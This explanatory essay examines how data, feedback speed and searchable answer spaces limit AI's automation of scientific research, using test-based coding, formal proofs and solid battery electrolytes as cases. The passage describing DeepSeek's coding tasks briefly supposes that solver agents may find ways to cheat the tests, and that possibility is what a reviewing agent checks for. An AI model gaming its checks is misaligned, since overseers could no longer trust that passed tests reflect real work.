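# Limits to automating scientific research with AI: data, feedback and search spaces

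## What AI needs from a task: data, feedback and a searchable space

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now carry out parts of scientific research, such as searching the literature, writing and running code, proving theorems, and proposing molecules or materials for a laboratory to make. Most recent systems are built around a large language model, a program that learns from text to produce text. A research agent is such a model connected to tools and run in a loop, so that it works through many research steps with little supervision.

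People disagree about how much of science AI can take over. One common view is that it depends on the task, and that AI does well where it has many examples to learn from, a quick and reliable way to score an answer, and a space of possible answers that someone can write down and search. On this view, much of science does not meet these conditions, but business tasks often do. Business tasks here means paid work with a known kind of output, such as answering a customer, fixing a program or preparing a report.

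The search space of a problem is the set of all candidate answers, such as all the programs, proofs or chemical compositions one could try. A checker accepts or rejects a candidate, and may be a test suite, a simulator, an experiment or a human judge. "Feedback signal" is a broader term for any information about how good an answer was, from a test result to a person's rating.

### How a current model learns

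Developers first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pre-training. The model takes in a passage and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token more probable. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a model pre-trained on 45 trillion tokens of text and images. Pre-training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts.

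Pretraining a language model depends on data, because the model can learn only from what people have recorded. The text supplies the feedback, since it already contains the right continuation, and the search space at each step is only the model's vocabulary.

The second stage brings in human preferences. Developers usually begin by fine-tuning the model on good example answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, receives a score for each, and shifts towards answers that score well. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from a reward model, a second model trained on people's comparisons of answers to predict which they would prefer. Feedback is the critical condition here, and it is met only to the extent that people can recognise a good answer when they read one. Most people can tell which of two replies to a customer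 is clearer, but very few could tell from two chemical formulas which will make the better battery.

In the third stage, an automatic check supplies the score by testing, for example, whether the final number matches the answer key or the program passes its tests. Researchers call this a verifiable reward. It requires a checker and a search space in which the model already finds a correct answer some of the time. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) isolated the second requirement in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* by rewarding several small open models only for producing one exact line of film dialogue. Training raised Qwen2-7B's success rate from 3.5% to 99.9%, and Qwen3-1.7B's from about 0.5% to 10%. Qwen3-8B never produced the line before training and never learned to, because if every answer in a batch scores zero, the scores contain no information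 about which way to adjust the model.

Partial credit can get round this. On a competition problem about counting the integer solutions of an equation, pass-or-fail rewards raised another small model's success rate from about 4% to 10%, while rewarding each of several intermediate steps raised it to 92%. A version that Clay and colleagues had first trained to avoid the right answer stayed at zero either way, although it did learn some of the steps. Both are toy cases, one involving a single sentence and the other a single equation. In the second, a language model gave the partial credit by comparing each attempt with the parts of a known solution, which isn't possible for an unsolved research problem.

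The stages overlap in practice, and developers have put increasing effort into the later ones. For its V4 series, DeepSeek trained separate expert models for mathematics, coding, agent work and instruction following, each with rewards fitted to its field's criteria for success, and then trained a single model to imitate them all (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). For V4.1-Flash, the company kept the same training algorithms and worked on the tasks. It attributes essentially all the gains from this phase to the scale, diversity and verifiability of the training material.

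Each of those tasks has a problem, an environment to work in and a verification system. To make coding tasks, software agents take a public GitHub project and first establish whether it can run in an isolated container and be checked automatically. They drop projects that can't, so the selection of coding tasks favours work that can be checked automatically. For the remaining projects, they write tests that fail now and should pass after the change, and pick others that pass now and should still pass afterwards. Several agents then attempt the task while another looks for errors and ways to cheat. For office work, DeepSeek built imitations of common business software and replayed in them the failures that its employees had reported.

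DeepSeek finds that the finished model is fully capable of everyday coding and white-collar workflows but trails much larger models on science-oriented agent tasks. The company links this gap to expert knowledge. A lack of checkers cannot fully explain the gap, since larger models do better on the same tasks.

### Three published checklists

Several people have tried to say in advance which problems suit AI. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, received a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. In his Nobel lecture, Hassabis (2024), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI*, gave three criteria for a suitable problem:

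- a massive combinatorial search space, that is, one whose candidates are combinations of many smaller choices;
- a clear objective function, or metric, to optimise against;
- lots of data, an accurate and efficient simulator, or both.

For tasks that meet these requirements, the method is to learn a model of the space from the data or the simulator, then use that model to guide a search towards a high score.

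Hassabis's first criterion treats a vast search space as a reason to use AI, though people often cite the vastness of scientific possibility as the main obstacle to it. The board game Go has about 10^170 possible positions and a typical protein has perhaps 10^300 possible shapes, far too many to try them all, so it helps to have a system that has learned which options are plausible. In a small space, an ordinary program could check every option. In a later conversation with his Google colleague James Manyika, *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), he asks whether a problem can "be described as or converted into" such a space, which emphasizes how the problem is described.

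So the size of the search space alone is not the obstacle. The experiment with the film quotation also shows this. Qwen2-7B and Qwen3-8B faced practically the same space of possible sentences, but one succeeded completely and the other failed completely. They differed in base rate, the share of candidates that are right before any checking. A search requires candidates that someone can write down and score, and proposals good enough that at least some score above zero.

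The AI researcher Jason Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, starts from the checking. Some tasks are much easier to verify than to solve, a Sudoku being the standard case. Others run the opposite way. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a second, and it would take years to find out whether it does people good. Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI on a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is", and that AI will eventually solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He breaks verifiability into five properties:

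1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Speed: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Scalability: many checks can run at the same time.
4. Low noise: the result of the check tracks the real quality of the solution as closely as possible.
5. Continuous reward: one can rank many solutions to the same problem by how good they are.

People can make some tasks easier to check by preparing answers or tests in advance. An answer key makes a mathematics exercise trivial to check, and a thorough set of tests makes a program nearly as easy to check.

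As evidence for the law, Wei points out that AI has solved most of the benchmarks that researchers have proposed. But a benchmark without the first four properties is unlikely to have become popular, as he half acknowledges, so the record contains few hard-to-check tasks for comparison. It is good evidence that AI tends to solve easily checked tasks, but much weaker evidence that it tends not to solve others. The law also applies only to solvable tasks, so when AI fails at an easily checked problem, the failure can be explained by calling the problem unsolvable.

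The oldest of the checklists concerns jobs. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell wrote it for the journal *Science*, when most successful systems learned from labelled examples. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell (2017), in *What can machine learning do*, gave eight signs that a task suits machine learning:

1. The task maps well-defined inputs to well-defined outputs, as in labelling an image or predicting whether a borrower will default.
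2. Large digital datasets of such input-output pairs exist, or people can create them.
3. The task gives clear feedback, with goals and metrics that one can define.
4. It involves no long chains of reasoning that draw on varied background knowledge or common sense.
5. Nobody needs a detailed explanation of how the system reached its decision.
6. Users can tolerate errors and do not need a provably correct or optimal answer.
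7. The thing to be learned does not change quickly over time.
8. The task needs no special dexterity, physical skill or mobility.

The fourth item holds less well now. By early 2026 Hassabis could cite a Google model that had reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad problems, which consist almost entirely of long chains of reasoning. But Brynjolfsson and Mitchell had already noted an exception to their rule. Machines mastered chess and Go, which involve long planning, because a computer can simulate these games perfectly and so generate millions of correctly labelled examples for itself. Verifiable rewards later extended this exception to mathematics and code.

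All the lists include a clear goal and a way to measure progress towards it, but they differ on data. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell want large datasets, Hassabis accepts a simulator instead, and Wei does not mention data. A fast checker also produces data, because each attempt it scores becomes another example. Data and feedback can therefore partly replace each other, which makes the difference between the lists smaller than it looks. The hard cases are those where both are scarce. Only Hassabis names the search space as a condition, but Brynjolfsson and Mitchell come close in their 2017 article when they discuss design. They observe that a machine can produce an original heat exchanger, provided that people specify the properties they want and a simulator can evaluate the alternatives.

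### Three tasks compared

Three tasks illustrate these conditions. The first is repairing a program that comes with automatic tests. The second is proving a theorem in a proof assistant, software that checks each step of a proof written in a formal language. The third is finding a solid electrolyte, a solid material that conducts ions between a battery's electrodes and would replace today's flammable liquids. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses this search as its running example of a problem that is hard to verify. *Breaking Bottlenecks in Solid Electrolyte Discovery with Large Artificial Intelligence Models* (Cheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reviews why the search is slow, and *When Literature Data Mislead Artificial Intelligence in Materials Discovery* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines the published measurements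 from which an AI system would have to learn.

| | Fixing a program that has tests | Proving a theorem in a proof assistant | Finding a solid battery electrolyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Data** | Vast public code, with its history of changes | Libraries of formal proofs, far smaller than the stock of code, plus ordinary mathematical writing | 3,814 materials with about 27,600 conductivity values in the collection of Wang and colleagues; few records of failure |
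| **Speed of feedback** | Usually seconds to minutes | Seconds, with a detailed error message | Hours for a calculation; up to months for a synthesis |
| **Cost of feedback** | Computing time | Computing time | Computing time for a calculation; skilled labour, materials and instruments for an experiment |
| **Noise in feedback** | Tests let some wrong programs through | Almost none about the proof, though the formal statement may not express the intended theorem | Calculations give a proxy; measurements vary between laboratories and need interpretation |
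| **Search space** | Any edit to the code | Any sequence of formal steps | One can list compositions and crystal structures, but processing and interfaces only in part |

A proxy, in the last column, is a quantity that is easy to measure and stands in for the one that matters. Bisht and colleagues give the example of density functional theory, a quantum-mechanical method of calculation that takes hours and returns only a proxy for a material's stability. Even a perfect figure for stability would not be enough, because a practical electrolyte must also conduct ions well, block electrons, withstand the battery's voltage, hold together mechanically, and stay in good contact with both electrodes. Cheng and colleagues find no family of materials that meets all the practical requirements. Sulfides conduct about as well as liquids but react with moisture, while oxides are stable but brittle. How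 much conductivity a system should trade for less brittleness depends on the battery and the factory, so there is no single score of the kind that Hassabis and Wei both require.

Data are also scarce. The earlier Liverpool Ionics dataset (2023) had 820 entries, 465 of them at room temperature, according to the 2025 dataset paper *OBELiX*. The newer total of 3,814 materials is a real advance, but AlphaFold's developers started with about 170,000 experimentally determined protein structures, and Hassabis has called a slightly lower figure "just about enough".

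Many of the numbers are also ambiguous. Wang and colleagues read one plotted point from a paper under three plausible interpretations of the axis label, and the resulting conductivities differed by a factor of 300. In another case, a database recorded a value in siemens per metre as siemens per centimetre, a hundredfold error, and a machine-learning study then used that database. They also found that the text and the figure disagreed in nine of 83 papers on gel electrolytes. Routine screening for outliers misses such errors because the wrong values still look plausible. The literature also mostly leaves out failed syntheses, which a system would need in order to learn what to avoid.

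The search can still succeed. Cheng and colleagues cite a project in which an optimisation algorithm chose the processing conditions for a lithium sulfide electrolyte. It found settings that chemists would not have guessed, and these gave higher conductivity and a shorter, cooler synthesis. The researchers had turned part of the problem into a list of adjustable settings and a number to improve, the conversion Hassabis asks for.

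The table also exaggerates the contrast between software and science. Bisht and colleagues chose electrolytes because they lie at the difficult end of the range. Protein structure prediction is also science, and it had plentiful data and an agreed measure of accuracy. A lot of commercial software has poor tests or none.

### The claim under test

The claim has to take a form that evidence could contradict. Here is one. *Current AI systems match skilled people at a task, without a person correcting each answer, when the task offers many examples or a faithful simulator, a checker that is quick and cheap and seldom accepts a wrong answer, and candidates that one can write down in a form the checker can handle. Where one of these is missing, performance falls off sharply. Most business tasks meet the conditions, and most problems in the laboratory sciences fail at least one of them.*

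Plentiful data, fast feedback and a searchable space would not be necessary conditions if AI systems regularly made discoveries where data is scarce and checks are slow, with no more human help than they get in programming. Repeated failure at tasks that meet every condition would show that the conditions are not sufficient. A fair test requires rating each task before looking at how AI did on it, because calling a task "checkable" only after a machine has solved it makes the claim true by definition.

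The claim may well be weakest for business. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell thought some sales work was a very good fit for machine learning, because online chats leave transcripts and a sale is a clear outcome. But they also said the correct answer is hard to obtain in hiring decisions and legal cases, and they expected a machine to sort a lawyer's documents long before it could devise a winning strategy. There is also no automated test for a report prepared for a manager. If AI does such work well anyway, then either human judgement provides good enough feedback or the conditions matter less than claimed. These two explanations have quite different consequences for science.

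The claim is about solving a problem that someone has already stated, not about choosing which problem to work on. "Asking the right question is the hardest part of science," says Hassabis, who wrote one of the checklists. He proposes testing whether a system trained on nothing later than 1910 could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. In early 2026 he thought the answer was clearly no. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell, who wrote another checklist, expected people to spend more of their time defining goals as machines got better at reaching them. In the electrolyte search, a program can generate materials to meet almost any stated target, but a person decides whether the target should be conductivity, stability at the interfaces or ease of manufacture.

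Choosing research problems may be one more skill for which data are scarce and feedback is slow. Bisht and colleagues instead regard it as categorically different from solving them, because a good choice weighs theoretical significance, feasibility and the needs of a field in ways that are hard to specify formally. But one of their own remedies is to train systems on public peer reviews so that models can learn scientific judgement from examples, which treats choosing problems as a skill that can be learned from data. DeepSeek already trains its model to invent tasks and rewards it when they are difficult and free of errors. Both properties can be checked within a day or so, whereas a field may take twenty years to find out whether a question was worth asking.

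## What theory says about searching with an imperfect check

A mathematical model of discovery can show what follows from stated conditions, including what a system loses when its data, feedback or search space falls short, but it cannot show how good AI is at science. Estimates from such models of how much AI could speed up research vary widely, and much of the variation comes from different assumptions about testing.

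### Generate, verify, accumulate, retrain

*NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) models discovery as a loop with four steps. A generator, such as a language model, proposes a batch of candidates, and a checker accepts or rejects each one. The system adds the accepted candidates to an archive, then retrains the generator on that archive. Retraining changes how likely the generator is to propose each candidate in the next batch. AlphaProof, the Google DeepMind system that reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, works this way.

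Suppose the domain contains a finite number of right answers and the archive starts with no wrong ones in it. Avestimehr and colleagues prove that the loop will eventually find every right answer, with probability 1, if four conditions hold:

1. The archive never loses a right answer.
2. Every right answer still missing keeps a real chance of turning up. Its chances of appearing in each round must add up to infinity over endless rounds. A constant chance of one in a million is enough. A chance that halves every round is not, because the total never exceeds twice the chance in the first round.
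3. When a right answer does turn up, the checker accepts it with at least some fixed minimum probability.
4. The checker never accepts a wrong answer.

One of the two conditions on the checker is much stricter than the other. The theorem still holds if the checker rejects right answers nine times out of ten, since a rejected answer will come up again. But a single wrong acceptance breaks the guarantee, because the wrong answer stays in the archive and the generator trains on it. The theorem also gives no rate, so the search may take too long to be practical.

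The condition on missing answers is the one that retraining itself can break. In the simplest version of the model, the system multiplies each candidate's probability by a factor that grows with its score, then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1:

next probability ∝ current probability × e^(strength × score)

If an answer already in the archive scores higher than one still missing, each round makes the missing answer less likely to be generated relative to the found one. Suppose the found answer starts out a thousand times as likely as the missing one, each retraining cuts the missing answer's relative chance by a further 10%, and each round has ten candidates. Over an unlimited number of rounds, the missing answer is then expected to appear at most 0.1 times, so the search has at least a 90% chance of never finding it, even though it could have appeared in the first round.

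Avestimehr and colleagues show that anchoring prevents this lock-in. Each retraining also pulls the generator back towards a fixed base distribution, such as the original pretrained model's, so old advantages fade a little every round instead of accumulating. If the search starts from the base, no candidate's probability departs from its base value by more than a factor of e^C. Here C is the reinforcement strength times the range of the scores, divided by the anchor strength. With a reinforcement strength of 1, scores between 0 and 1 and an anchor strength of 0.5, C is 2 and the factor is about 7.4. An answer that the base model would produce once in a million tries then never becomes rarer than once in 7.4 million. With an anchor strength of 0.1, the factor is about 22,000, so the guarantee still holds but is of almost no practical use.

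Both results rest on a formula for probabilities, and a real neural network may behave differently in training. The lock-in result also requires the found answer to outscore the missing one in every round. A score that rewarded novelty could remove that advantage, as could one that rewarded resemblance to earlier successes, if the missing answer resembled them.

Anchoring cannot help with an answer that the generator never produces, because the method multiplies probabilities and zero times anything is zero. A language model gives almost every string of text some tiny probability, so Avestimehr and colleagues define the limit in terms of "effective support", the answers a system has a non-negligible chance of producing within its computing budget. Qwen3-8B's failure in the film-dialogue experiment was a small example of this limit.

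Something else has to widen the search, such as random mutation, new combinations of old pieces, or a person. The model treats the human contribution as a product of separate factors. Suppose a chemist steers the generator towards a family of compounds in which right answers are 20 times as common, and a reviewer recovers enough wrongly rejected candidates to raise the share of right answers accepted from 45% to 90%. Together they produce 40 times as many discoveries from the same number of candidates. The factors multiply this way only while discoveries are so rare that duplicates hardly matter.

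### When the checker accepts wrong answers

Real checkers accept some wrong answers, and the problem is much worse when right answers are rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 candidates are right, and a checker accepts 90% of right answers and 1% of wrong ones. It classifies about 99% of the candidates correctly, but it accepts 9 right answers and about 100 wrong ones, so about eleven in twelve of the answers it accepts are wrong.

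| Candidates | Checker | Right answers passed | Wrong answers passed | Share of accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000, of which 10 right | Accepts 90% of right, 1% of wrong | 9 | About 100 | 8% |
| 1,000,000, of which 10 right | Accepts 90% of right, 1% of wrong | 9 | About 10,000 | 0.09% |
| 1,000,000, of which 10 right | Proof assistant | 10 | 0 | 100% |

In the middle row, the base rate is 1 in 100,000 and the same checker is almost useless. With a proof assistant, the base rate affects only how many candidates must be generated. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) calls such a checker an oracle and notes that most fields have none.

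More attempts do not solve the problem. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for a system that makes N attempts at a task and submits one of the accepted candidates at random:

chance of submitting a right answer = (a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

Here *a* is the chance that a single attempt is both right and accepted, and *s* is the chance that it is accepted at all. For the first row of the table, *a* is 0.0009 and *s* is about 0.0109. A hundred attempts give a 5.5% chance of submitting a right answer, a thousand give 8.3%, and a million still give 8.3%, because the part of the formula that contains N can only rise to 1, which leaves a ceiling of *a* divided by *s*. The formula assumes that attempts at the same task are independent. If a system submits its top-scoring candidate, the ceiling depends on how trustworthy the very highest scores are, which is a weak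 point of over-optimised reward models.

The value of a list on which 8% of the entries are right depends on how it is used. If the system acts on its answers directly, accepting one is worthwhile only when the benefit of a right answer is at least eleven times the harm of a wrong one. As a shortlist for a better test, the same list is very good. The first test has cut 10,000 entries to 109, and right answers are about 80 times as common among them. A second test with the same error rates, whose mistakes were independent of the first's, would leave 8 right answers and 1 wrong one. Laboratories that screen in stages rely on this effect, which weakens the case for reading the table pessimistically.

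This calculation assumes that the checks err independently. Iyengar had eight language models judge answers to MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, and found that a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight. If half of the 100 wrong candidates in the first row were of this kind, some 50 would survive any number of repeats. Adding judges can even do harm. A majority vote lowers the ceiling whenever it multiplies wrong acceptances by a larger factor than right ones, and the judges met this condition on MATH-500, though not on GPQA, a set of science questions. Laboratory tests have a similar weakness. Repeating an assay averages out random noise, but it does not remove a false positive caused by an impurity that mimics the effect.

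An imperfect check also limits search in programming. Stroebl and colleagues had models of that period write at least 200 solutions to each problem in HumanEval, a set of short coding tasks. They used the benchmark's ordinary tests as the checker and a much larger hidden set of tests to determine whether solutions were correct. Among solutions that passed the ordinary tests, those from weaker models failed the hidden ones more often. Some weak models could therefore never match a single attempt by a strong one, even with unlimited attempts. When the researchers penalized wrong answers, the best number of attempts was often five or fewer, because a problem that takes many attempts tends to be a hard one, on which a wrong answer is more likely to pass the ordinary tests. But a subset of tasks with poor tests produced most of the effect, and a software company can write better tests, while a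 laboratory may not be able to improve its checks as cheaply.

The base rate also falls as a search goes on, because a system finds the common right answers early and those that remain are rarer. Avestimehr and colleagues call the result a contamination trap and give a formula for the highest false-positive rate a system can tolerate. Suppose the checker accepts 90% of right answers and users can tolerate one wrong entry in every ten new ones. The checker may then accept at most about one in 10,000 wrong candidates when new right answers make up 1 in 1,000 candidates, and about one in a million when they make up 1 in 100,000. If ten times the effort per check cut false positives tenfold, going from a 1% false-positive rate to one in a million would take 10,000 times the effort on every candidate.

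Retraining makes the problem worse because the generator learns to produce more candidates like the wrong ones that were kept. But the problem depends on most candidates being wrong. If the generator improves enough that few of its candidates are wrong, a less accurate check is enough again.

### What each further discovery costs

Suppose, in the same model, that the right answers are ranked by how often the loop finds them, and that the answer at rank j appears with frequency proportional to 1/j^α, where α is greater than 1. Avestimehr and colleagues show that the amount of generation needed to make D distinct discoveries then grows as D^α, because the system keeps finding the common answers again before it reaches the rare ones.

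With α = 2, ten times the discoveries require a hundred times the generation, and the thousandth discovery takes about ten times as much as the hundredth. With α = 1.2, ten times the discoveries require only about 16 times as much. These figures are not estimates for particular fields. Avestimehr and colleagues give illustrative values of about 2 for elementary mathematics and 1.05 for open problems, but call them heuristic placeholders. Open problems have the lower value, despite being harder, because α describes how quickly the supply of easy finds runs out. The difficulty of getting any answer at all is captured by the constant that multiplies the power law, which the law leaves unspecified.

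Progress can continue even as each discovery requires more computing, if the available computing also grows. When available computing doubles every year, the number of discoveries still grows exponentially, doubling every α years (every two years for α = 2).

Besides the power-law ranking, the law requires that a steady share of candidates be right, counting repeats, and that the checker keep accepting right ones at a steady rate. It includes the cost of generating candidates but not of checking them. It also treats discoveries as separate items on a fixed list. Avestimehr and colleagues list new instruments and new concepts, which can bring whole classes of answers within reach, among the things their model does not capture.

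### How many checks fit in a day

An analysis that ignores the effort of checking candidates leaves out most of the effort in most laboratory work. A ten-second test can run 8,640 times a day on one machine, while a month-long synthesis can run only twelve times a year on one laboratory bench. If one candidate in 1,000 is right and both checks are perfect, the machine confirms eight or nine right answers a day on average, while the bench takes an average of about 83 years to confirm its first.

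An appendix to *NOVA* gives the number of candidates a budget can support as the budget divided by the cost of generating and checking one candidate. If a candidate costs $1 to propose and $999 to test, making proposals free lets a laboratory process only 0.1% more candidates.

Adding benches lets a laboratory run more tests, but it doesn't let the laboratory learn from them more often. A laboratory that runs a hundred syntheses at once, in twelve batches a year, completes 1,200 syntheses but has only twelve chances a year to learn from one batch before choosing the next. *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2023) uses an economic model of research as a search to compare testing in parallel with testing in sequence. Parallel testing saves time, while sequential testing lets the scientist stop at the first success and gains more from investment that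 makes each test faster. In the model, slow tests in parallel and fast tests in sequence are both stable arrangements, and the paper argues that public money might help move a field from one to the other. Canada's government has funded robotic "self-driving labs" with much the same aim.

Software already has the fast sequential arrangement. In the slide presentation *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, Oettl (2026) points out that drugs and chips need physical tests, whereas an AI system working on software can go through every stage thousands of times without any. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) say the same of machine-learning research in *AI in Science*, because code allows thousands of experiments a day. But some checks in business are slow. For example, a company has to wait a year to find out whether a new contract keeps customers for a year.

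### Where simulation offers no shortcut

In the Wolfram Institute's *Can AI Solve Science?*, the physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram argues that for some systems, no fast simulation can replace a slow experiment. His standard examples are cellular automata, rows of coloured cells in which a simple rule sets each cell's next colour from the present colours of the cell and its neighbours. Some rules produce stripes that are easy to continue, but others, such as rule 30, produce patterns so irregular that the only known way to get the thousandth row is to compute every row before it.

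Wolfram calls this computational irreducibility. He regards everything a physical system does as a computation, and holds that all computations, including those of people and AI systems, have the same upper limit of sophistication. If so, no predictor can systematically reach an outcome faster than the system it predicts. The argument depends on this principle, which is a conjecture and has not been proved for chemistry or biology.

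Wolfram also trained a neural network with about 800,000 adjustable numbers on 32 million examples of one automaton, showing it the top half of each pattern and asking for the bottom half. It predicted the simple regions correctly but the complicated ones only roughly, and once a prediction went slightly wrong, it got steadily worse. This result fits the theory but supports it only weakly, because the network was small and its error had fallen in sudden jumps during training. Wolfram allows that more such jumps might have followed.

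The best reply to the argument comes from Wolfram himself, who holds that an irreducible system always has infinitely many "pockets of computational reducibility", aspects that can be predicted with limited effort, and that science mostly works inside them. A short equation gives the pressure of a gas, even though nobody can follow every molecule in it. A battery chemist wants to know whether a solid conducts ions and doesn't need the path of each atom. AlphaFold predicts a protein's final shape without simulating how it folds. Wolfram expects AI to help find more of these regularities. His theory does not guarantee that the quantity somebody needs, such as the toxicity of a new drug in people, lies in one of these pockets, and researchers can only find that out case by case.

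Irreducibility would apply to programming as well as science, because running an arbitrary program may be the only sure way to learn what it does. Programmers can tolerate this because a run usually takes seconds. The argument sets a minimum number of steps for a check, but the practical difficulty is how long each step takes.

### One fast stage among many slow ones

So far the calculations have concerned a single search. A research project also includes grant applications, hiring, ethics reviews and a good deal of waiting. Amdahl's law, which comes from computer engineering, gives the effect of speeding up one part of such a sequence:

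overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Here *p* is the share of total time that the stage takes and *s* is how many times faster it becomes. If AI makes a stage that takes 5% of the time 100 times faster, the result is 1 / (0.95 + 0.0005), or about 1.05. The project goes about 5% faster, and making the stage instantaneous would hardly change that.

In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, the biologist Blekhman applies this example to the time biomedical researchers spend reading and forming hypotheses. He contrasts it with the 12 to 18 months between submitting a grant application and receiving the money, the months needed to breed mice with the right genes, the years needed to recruit patients, and a long list of approvals. The formula is beyond dispute, so the conclusion depends on the 5%, which Blekhman assumes rather than measures. If the accelerated stage took half of the time,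 the project would go nearly twice as fast, and at 90% about nine times as fast. Finding the real share requires evidence such as surveys of scientists.

The slow stages can also be shortened. Blekhman describes Capable, a San Francisco company that says it can go from an AI-led drug design to experimental data within 24 hours. He counts only one of the six parts of its system, drug design, as AI. The company got its speed by building its own animal facility, getting protocols approved in advance and keeping veterinarians on standby. Blekhman concludes that the gains come from rebuilding the laboratory. The example also shows that the 95% can shrink when someone has a reason to spend money on it, such as a large supply of promising candidates.

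Jones (2025) generalizes the argument in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*. In his model, a laboratory divides a fixed budget among many tasks. The gain from automation depends on the share of tasks machines can do, their cost advantage over people, and how much a slow task holds up the rest. In the strictest case, where all tasks must advance in step, Jones's formula becomes Amdahl's, with money in place of time. Milder bottlenecks give larger gains. If machines can do half of the tasks at a hundredth of the human cost, progress per dollar roughly doubles in the strictest case and increases by a factor of about 3.3 with a moderate bottleneck (−1 on Jones's scale).

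Jones shows that, in the short run, a small improvement in the machines raises the rate of progress in proportion to their share of research spending. If a fifth of the budget goes on machines, making them 10% more productive raises the rate of progress by about 2%. As the machines improve, the tasks they do become cheaper and their share of spending falls, so each further gain in intelligence raises progress by less. Letting machines take over additional tasks has the opposite effect. These results assume that tasks cannot substitute for one another, which would be false if, for example, a very good prediction made an experiment unnecessary.

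Amdahl's law also applies to the economy. Agrawal and colleagues report an estimate by the economist Chad Jones that automating all cognitive labour, roughly a third of the economy (*p* = 1/3), would raise output by only 50% even if the machines were infinitely productive.

### Cheap ideas and the choice of experiments

In the 2026 model of Agrawal and colleagues, research productivity is the product of four terms: how readily a team generates questions, how readily it finds ideas to answer them, how likely each test is to succeed, and how many tests a scientist can perform in a given time. A hundredfold gain in any one term therefore raises overall productivity a hundredfold, whereas Amdahl's law gave a gain of 5%.

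The two can both be correct because they describe different kinds of improvement. Amdahl's law assumes that speeding up one stage leaves the others with as much work as before. Cutting a literature search from a month to an hour fits that assumption if the search leads to the same experiments. A model that picks better molecules does not fit it, because the laboratory has fewer failures to make and test. If each test succeeds with probability *q*, a team needs 1/*q* tests on average. For the bench that can run twelve syntheses a year, raising *q* from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 cuts the expected wait for a success from 83 years to ten months without making any single synthesis faster.

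The gain from choosing tests better is limited because the probability of success cannot exceed 1. A laboratory in which one test in five already succeeds can gain at most a factor of five this way. After that, only faster or more numerous tests will help. The product formula also measures output per scientist and assumes that the team always has enough scientists to run the tests it needs. It therefore leaves out delays such as queuing for an instrument or waiting for mice to age.

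Agrawal and colleagues treat both ideas and designs as combinations of existing elements. Twenty ideas can be combined in more than a million ways. For ideas, they assume that people can search only a small part of this space, and that this part grows in proportion to the number of ideas known. They choose this assumption to keep growth from exploding, not because they observed it in scientists. They think AI helps most with designs such as molecules, for which many earlier examples exist, and expect human judgement to matter more for ideas, where data are scarce.

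In the 2023 model, a predictive system gives every candidate a probability of success. The laboratory tests candidates from most to least likely to succeed. It stops at the first success, or when the next candidate's probability of success times the value of a success is less than the cost of a test. If a success is worth 1,000 times the cost of a test, the laboratory should keep testing until the probability falls below 1 in 1,000. Better predictions rank the successes higher, so the laboratory runs fewer tests, is more likely to find a success, and makes more profit. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026) extends the problem to language models, which can produce new candidates on demand, so the system has to decide at each point whether to generate more or spend money checking the best it has.

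Ranking candidates before testing them also avoids many false positives. In the earlier example, 10 of the 10,000 candidates were right. If a predictive model places 8 of those 10 in its top 100, and the laboratory tests only that 100, the same imperfect checker passes about 7 right answers and 1 wrong one, instead of 9 and 100. The laboratory misses two or three discoveries but runs 9,900 fewer tests. This works only if the predictive model and the test make different mistakes. If the model was trained on results from the same flawed assay, it will also rank highly the candidates that the assay wrongly passes.

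Agrawal and colleagues avoid this difficulty by assuming that a test never passes a wrong candidate. In a footnote, they allow for false positives but assume that a success is worth enough more to keep the average value of an accepted candidate the same. With the checker in the first row of the table, a success would have to be worth about twelve times as much, even if accepting a wrong candidate caused no loss. Their optimistic results therefore apply best where tests are slow but trustworthy, while *NOVA*'s warnings are most relevant where the check is poor.

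The reply also depends on a model that ranks candidates well, and so on good data, which fields such as solid electrolytes lack. An AI system can help fill these gaps if the laboratory lets it. Agrawal and colleagues consider a scientist who tests unlikely candidates from sparsely explored regions because the results will improve later predictions. Such a test costs as much as any other and will usually fail. A public laboratory might pay for it, but a company that needs a product this year may well not.

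A reader's comment on Blekhman's essay suggests checking whether a ranking is any good by testing two or three low-ranked candidates alongside the top-ranked ones each time and comparing their success rates over many rounds. Without this comparison, a laboratory may have a ranking that agrees with expert opinion but adds nothing to it.

*Superhuman science*, by the same three economists, shows that better predictions from AI can raise or lower the demand for later tests, depending on the type of innovation. A team may need fewer tests to find a good candidate, but projects that were once too unlikely to succeed may also become worth starting, and each of them needs its own tests. Agrawal and colleagues therefore warn that a field may not realise its gains from AI without a large investment in testing capacity.

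## Trials and deployments on business tasks

Evidence about AI on paid work comes from field trials, benchmarks and company reports. A field trial compares workers who have an AI tool with similar workers who do not. It gives a good estimate of how much the tool helps people, but shows little about what the tool could do alone. A benchmark can test AI working alone, but only on tasks its designers could score. A company report usually describes one successful project, so it can show that something is possible but not how often it would work elsewhere.

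### Customer support

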